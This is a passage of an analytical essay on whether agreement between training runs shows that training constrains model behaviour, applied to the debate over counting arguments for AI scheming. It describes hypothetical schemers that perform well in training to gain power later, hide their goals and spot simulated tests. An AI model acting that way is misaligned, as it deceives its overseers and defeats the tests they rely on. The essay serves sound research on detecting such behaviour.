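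The guarantee of zero errors also requires noise-free labels and a class that contains a perfect model. El-Yaniv and Wiener's *Agnostic Selective Classification* relaxes both requirements. Its classifier matches the best model in the class on the inputs it answers, even if that model makes mistakes. The exact method is hard to compute.

For linear classifiers, the original test is easy to run. One adds the new input to the training data with a positive label and checks whether a line can still separate the classes, then repeats the check with a negative label. If a line can do so in both cases, the input is in the disagreement region. Detectron, which trains a network to contradict the deployed one, is a looser version of this test for models too complex to check exactly.

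### Two rules that fit, one that training finds

For large neural networks, the disagreement region probably includes almost every input that differs from the training examples. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) cites an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the usual examples while rewarding them for errors on held-out data. These networks labeled nearly all the training data correctly but did no better than guessing on new data from the same source, while an ordinarily trained network reached 98.5% accuracy. The weights of the bad networks were often close to those of the good ones.

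The training labels alone therefore hardly constrain such a network, even on familiar inputs. When ordinary training runs agree, much of the constraint must come from the learner's bias, the tendency of a model design and training procedure to favor some models that fit the training data over others that fit it too.

Researchers isolated this bias by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two categories. Every passage in the first category was in Spanish and contained code, and every passage in the second was English prose. Sorting by language and sorting by the presence of code both fit these examples perfectly. When tested on Spanish prose and English passages containing code, where the two rules give opposite answers, the model sorted by language.

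They repeated the experiment with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, such as formality, emotional tone and false statements. They gave each feature a strength score and predicted that the model would follow the stronger feature in each pair. This prediction was right 92.4% of the time on pairs they had not used to calculate the scores. So the model's choice between the two rules was far from random, even though both fit the labels equally well.

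A different learner often learned a different rule, so the data alone did not determine the rule. The researchers also trained linear probes on the model's internal activations for the same kinds of passages. The probes' ranking of the features had a correlation of only 0.63 with the ranking from fine-tuning.

When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes switched which rule the learner picked up. Agreement between runs on Spanish prose would therefore reflect how strongly the learner prefers one feature to the other, not how many rules the data allow. The data allow at least two rules for every pair of features.

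More data can rule out an unwanted rule, but other unwanted rules may still fit. The researchers added a third kind of passage, labeled by the feature they wanted the model to use. For instance, if English code belongs in the first category, sorting by language alone no longer fits the data, but sorting by "Spanish or code" does. Across all pairs, the model handled the fourth, unseen kind of passage as intended in 69% of cases. Most failures involved safety-related features such as lying.

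These results are preliminary. AI agents carried out most of the work, the researchers did not review the code in detail, and they estimate about an 80% chance that the overall account is correct.

### How much a few runs can miss

Five runs are a small sample of what a training procedure can produce. If 10% of runs would show some behavior, the chance that none of five shows it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table gives this chance for larger samples. The last column gives the largest share of runs that could show the behavior, at 95% confidence, when none of the sampled runs shows it.

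| Runs without the behavior | Chance of this result if 10% of runs have it | Upper limit on the share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| 300 | Below 0.001% | 1.0% |

Counting pairs of runs can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Five runs form ten pairs, and if 10% of runs have the behavior, a random pair differs with probability 18%. If the ten pairs were independent, the chance that none differed would be only 14%. But each run appears in four pairs, so the true chance is 59%.

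If two models never disagree on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, their disagreement rate on that distribution is at most 0.03% at 95% confidence, which would still allow 300 disagreements over a million inputs. The result sets no limit on any other distribution, so the models could disagree on every input of a kind that the test never sampled.

Testing more inputs does not make up for having few runs. Even if five models agree on a billion inputs, up to 45% of runs could behave differently on those inputs. More ordinary runs also provide no evidence about models that fit the training data but never result from ordinary training. On Camelyon17, for example, ordinary networks mostly agreed on patches from the new hospital, but Detectron readily found other networks that fit the training data and contradicted them.

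These limits also assume that every run uses the same procedure. If a developer changes the learning rate or the mix of data, the earlier runs are not a random sample of what the new procedure would produce.

### The counting argument

How tightly training constrains behavior is central to a dispute about advanced AI. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether an AI system might perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls scheming. One argument for expecting scheming relies on the number of goals that fit the training data.

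Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, the system needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting the coins, collecting something that nearly always accompanies them, or obtaining the reward itself. A schemer's long-term goal could be almost anything, such as making paperclips or staples, or spreading happiness. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a system with any of these goals has a reason to do well. Among the possible systems that earn high reward, there are therefore more schemers than non-schemers. The argument concludes that, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

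*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) states the general argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Most of the dispute is about whether the learner's bias is such a reason.

Carlsmith doubts the strict version of the argument because training may favor one kind of model over another regardless of how many there are of each. Similarly, a town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but a person who prefers Mexican food may still choose the Mexican one. Selection can also offset a very large difference in numbers. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, and each training step could halve the set of candidates, about 100 steps would offset the difference, and large training runs may involve more than a million.

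Carlsmith gives more weight to the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training would avoid it. Also taking other considerations into account, Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods.

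### The comparison with overfitting

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. A network that handles new inputs correctly has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are far more functions of the second kind, so by that reasoning training should produce one of them.

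Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly every unseen problem, but real networks learn to generalize. Belrose and Pope conclude that training does not resemble a random draw from the functions that fit the training data, and that the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility, is unreliable. They find the hazy argument equally unconvincing, since there are also many ways to overfit. They put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

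Agreement between runs supports the first of these conclusions, even without labels. Two functions drawn at random from those that fit the addition data would agree on one in 19,999 unseen problems, or 0.005%. In a two-class task, they would agree on half of the unseen inputs, and with a thousand classes, on about 0.1%. The retrained ImageNet networks of D'Amour and colleagues, which had a thousand classes, agreed on about 49% of ObjectNet images. So even on a shift where networks disagree about half the time, training is far more selective than a uniform random choice among fitting functions.

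Belrose and Pope also cite Miller and colleagues as showing that training performance predicts test performance well, even on rather different test data. But the accuracy line relates accuracy on shifted data to accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, not on the training data itself, and models on the line can still do badly after a shift.

Commenters on the essay dispute the parallel between overfitting and scheming. One reply, which they credit to Hubinger, is to count settings of a network's weights instead of functions. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so on this count we should expect networks to generalize. The addition example therefore doesn't refute a counting argument that uses a suitable measure, but a defender of the argument still has to show that schemers are common under that measure. Another commenter asks what counting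 adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity.

A second reply is that good generalization on ordinary test problems is strong evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming. A network that has memorized its training problems gives wrong answers to new ones, so a test can expose it. A capable schemer would answer ordinary test problems correctly whatever its goal, because poor performance would interfere with its plan. The commenter who makes this point accepts that the counting argument would have little force if such sophisticated scheming were unlikely for other reasons.

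### Path dependence

The dispute also depends on how much training outcomes vary. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. They suspect, but do not prove, that several properties of training are correlated, including differences between random seeds, sensitivity to small changes in the setup, and whether structures learned early survive to the end. They mostly take no position on how path-dependent real training is.

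*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) argues that training favors deception both when path dependence is high, meaning that different training runs can end in very different models, and when it is low, meaning that they end in much the same one. Showing that runs agree would therefore not answer the argument. If low path dependence did lead to deceptive models, nearly every run would produce one.

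Carlsmith separates three questions that the term combines:

- Would the same training process with different starting weights give an importantly different result?
- Would a slightly different process do so?
- Does the result depend on the fact that training has to build a model step by step?

Measuring agreement between seeds directly tests only whether the starting weights affect the final model. Every seed could lead to the same model even if a short intervention early in training would have changed the result for all of them. Testing for that requires changing the training procedure.

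Differences between seeds don't show that the order of learning matters, either. Carlsmith discusses a hypothesis by Mingard and colleagues, who found that training sometimes behaves roughly as if it drew random starting weights repeatedly until one set fit the data. If training works this way, the order of learning is irrelevant, but two runs can still differ because they are separate draws. Carlsmith therefore thinks the hypothesis is compatible with cases where retrained language models generalize differently.

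Each kind of path dependence has a different practical consequence. Hebbar and Hubinger note that if small changes in setup matter little, laboratories with similar methods should get similar results, whether good or bad. If structures formed early persist through training, developers can learn more from checking a model halfway through. A commenter on their post adds that low path dependence is hard to show because two models with different weights would have to be equivalent on essentially all inputs, while a single important difference is enough to show high path dependence.

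### From agreement to constraint

One could reply to the counting argument that separately trained systems behave alike on shifted inputs, so training determines their behavior there. On this view, the number of other behaviors that fit the data is not, alone, a reason to expect one of them.

This inference depends on the runs being representative of what the procedure would produce. Researchers can train hundreds of copies of a small classifier. A developer who can afford only three full-scale runs, and finds no unwanted behavior in any of them, can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 63% of runs would show it. The developer could train more copies of a smaller model, but would then have to assume that the results carry over to the full-scale system.

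The inputs also have to be representative, which is especially difficult for scheming because the inputs of most concern are those that give a system a real opportunity to gain power. Carlsmith notes that such opportunities are dangerous or difficult to offer, so tests have to imitate them, and a capable schemer might recognize the imitation. Agreement on simulated opportunities would then be little evidence of agreement on a real one. This is less of a problem for an ordinary image classifier, because there is no reason to expect it to treat a photograph differently when it comes from a test.

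Even if both samples are adequate, the runs may agree because of something they share besides the training examples, such as a pretrained base model. To attribute the agreement to the fine-tuning data, the team would also have to vary the base model, the model design and the training method. Agreement across all of these would be much stronger evidence than agreement between seeds, but it would still cover only the learners that people have tried.

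Finally, training can consistently produce the wrong behavior. Networks that rely on the same spurious feature agree on their mistakes, and agents can fail in the same way. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. The agent learned to go right rather than to the coin. Placing the coin at random in a few percent of training games fixed the problem.

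Both sides can cite this result. Two simple rules fit the original games, and training produced the unintended one, as someone who accepts the counting argument would fear. But countless strange rules also fit the corrected games, and training produced the intended one. The commenter takes this as evidence that counting rules is a poor way to predict what a network learns. The learner's bias helped once someone had identified the main competing rule and the data excluded it.

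The table shows how agreement and disagreement between runs bear on the main claims in the dispute. It assumes that all the runs fit the training data equally well.

| Claim | If runs agree on shifted inputs | If runs disagree on shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Training picks at random from all functions that fit the data | Strong evidence against it | Still evidence against it, unless agreement is as low as chance |
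| The random seed affects behavior | Evidence against it on the tested kind of input | Confirms it |
| The data alone determine behavior | Compatible with it, but weak support | Refutes it |
| The order of learning affects behavior | Little evidence either way | Little evidence either way |
| The behavior is the intended one | Little evidence without labels | At least one run is wrong if only one output is acceptable |
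| Training will produce schemers | Little evidence if schemers would pass the test | Shows that outcomes vary, but not that any of them is scheming |

### Labels and goals

A label is a classifier's entire output for an input, so two classifiers that give the same label behave identically on that input. But a goal concerns what a system would do across many situations, and one action is usually consistent with many goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that learns to collect gold coins in an environment where coins are the only round gold objects. The goals "get gold coins" and "get round gold things" lead to the same actions throughout training, and to different actions only when the system encounters a round gold object that is not a coin.

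In this example, a suitable test can distinguish the goals, just as an image of a cow on sand can distinguish a rule based on the animal from one based on the background. But scheming could hide the difference. Five schemers with different long-term goals might all give the answers developers want, since doing so would serve each goal. They would then agree as much as five well-behaved systems, so their agreement should not change anyone's estimate of whether they are scheming.

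Training might not even settle which goal a schemer has. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that once a system is scheming, the content of its goal no longer affects its performance in training. The goal could therefore drift from one schemer goal to another without changing the outputs that training rewards. Models from separate runs might produce all the same outputs while having very different goals.

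Belrose and Pope think a network learns many context-dependent habits rather than a goal stored separately from its behavior. People may describe these habits as a goal if that summarizes the behavior well. They compare the question of a system's true goal to an old puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. In their view, if both descriptions predict the same snaps in every situation the frog is likely to meet, there is no further fact that evolution had to get right.

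On this view, agreement in behavior is better evidence of agreement in goals, but only if it covers enough situations. Belrose and Pope themselves say that a goal cannot change without changing behavior in some possible scenario. Two systems with different goals can still agree throughout a test that omits that scenario. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how likely such scenarios are, and about whether habits learned in training would carry over to them.

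Tests in which different goals lead to different choices would be more informative than agreement on ordinary tasks. Carlsmith suggests studying whether systems trained on tasks of different lengths would give up some gold coins now to get more after the period that training rewarded. The experiments would use systems that do not yet understand that they are in training, and so have no reason to disguise their choices. Repeating such an experiment with many seeds would show how consistently training produces the same time horizon, at least in such systems.
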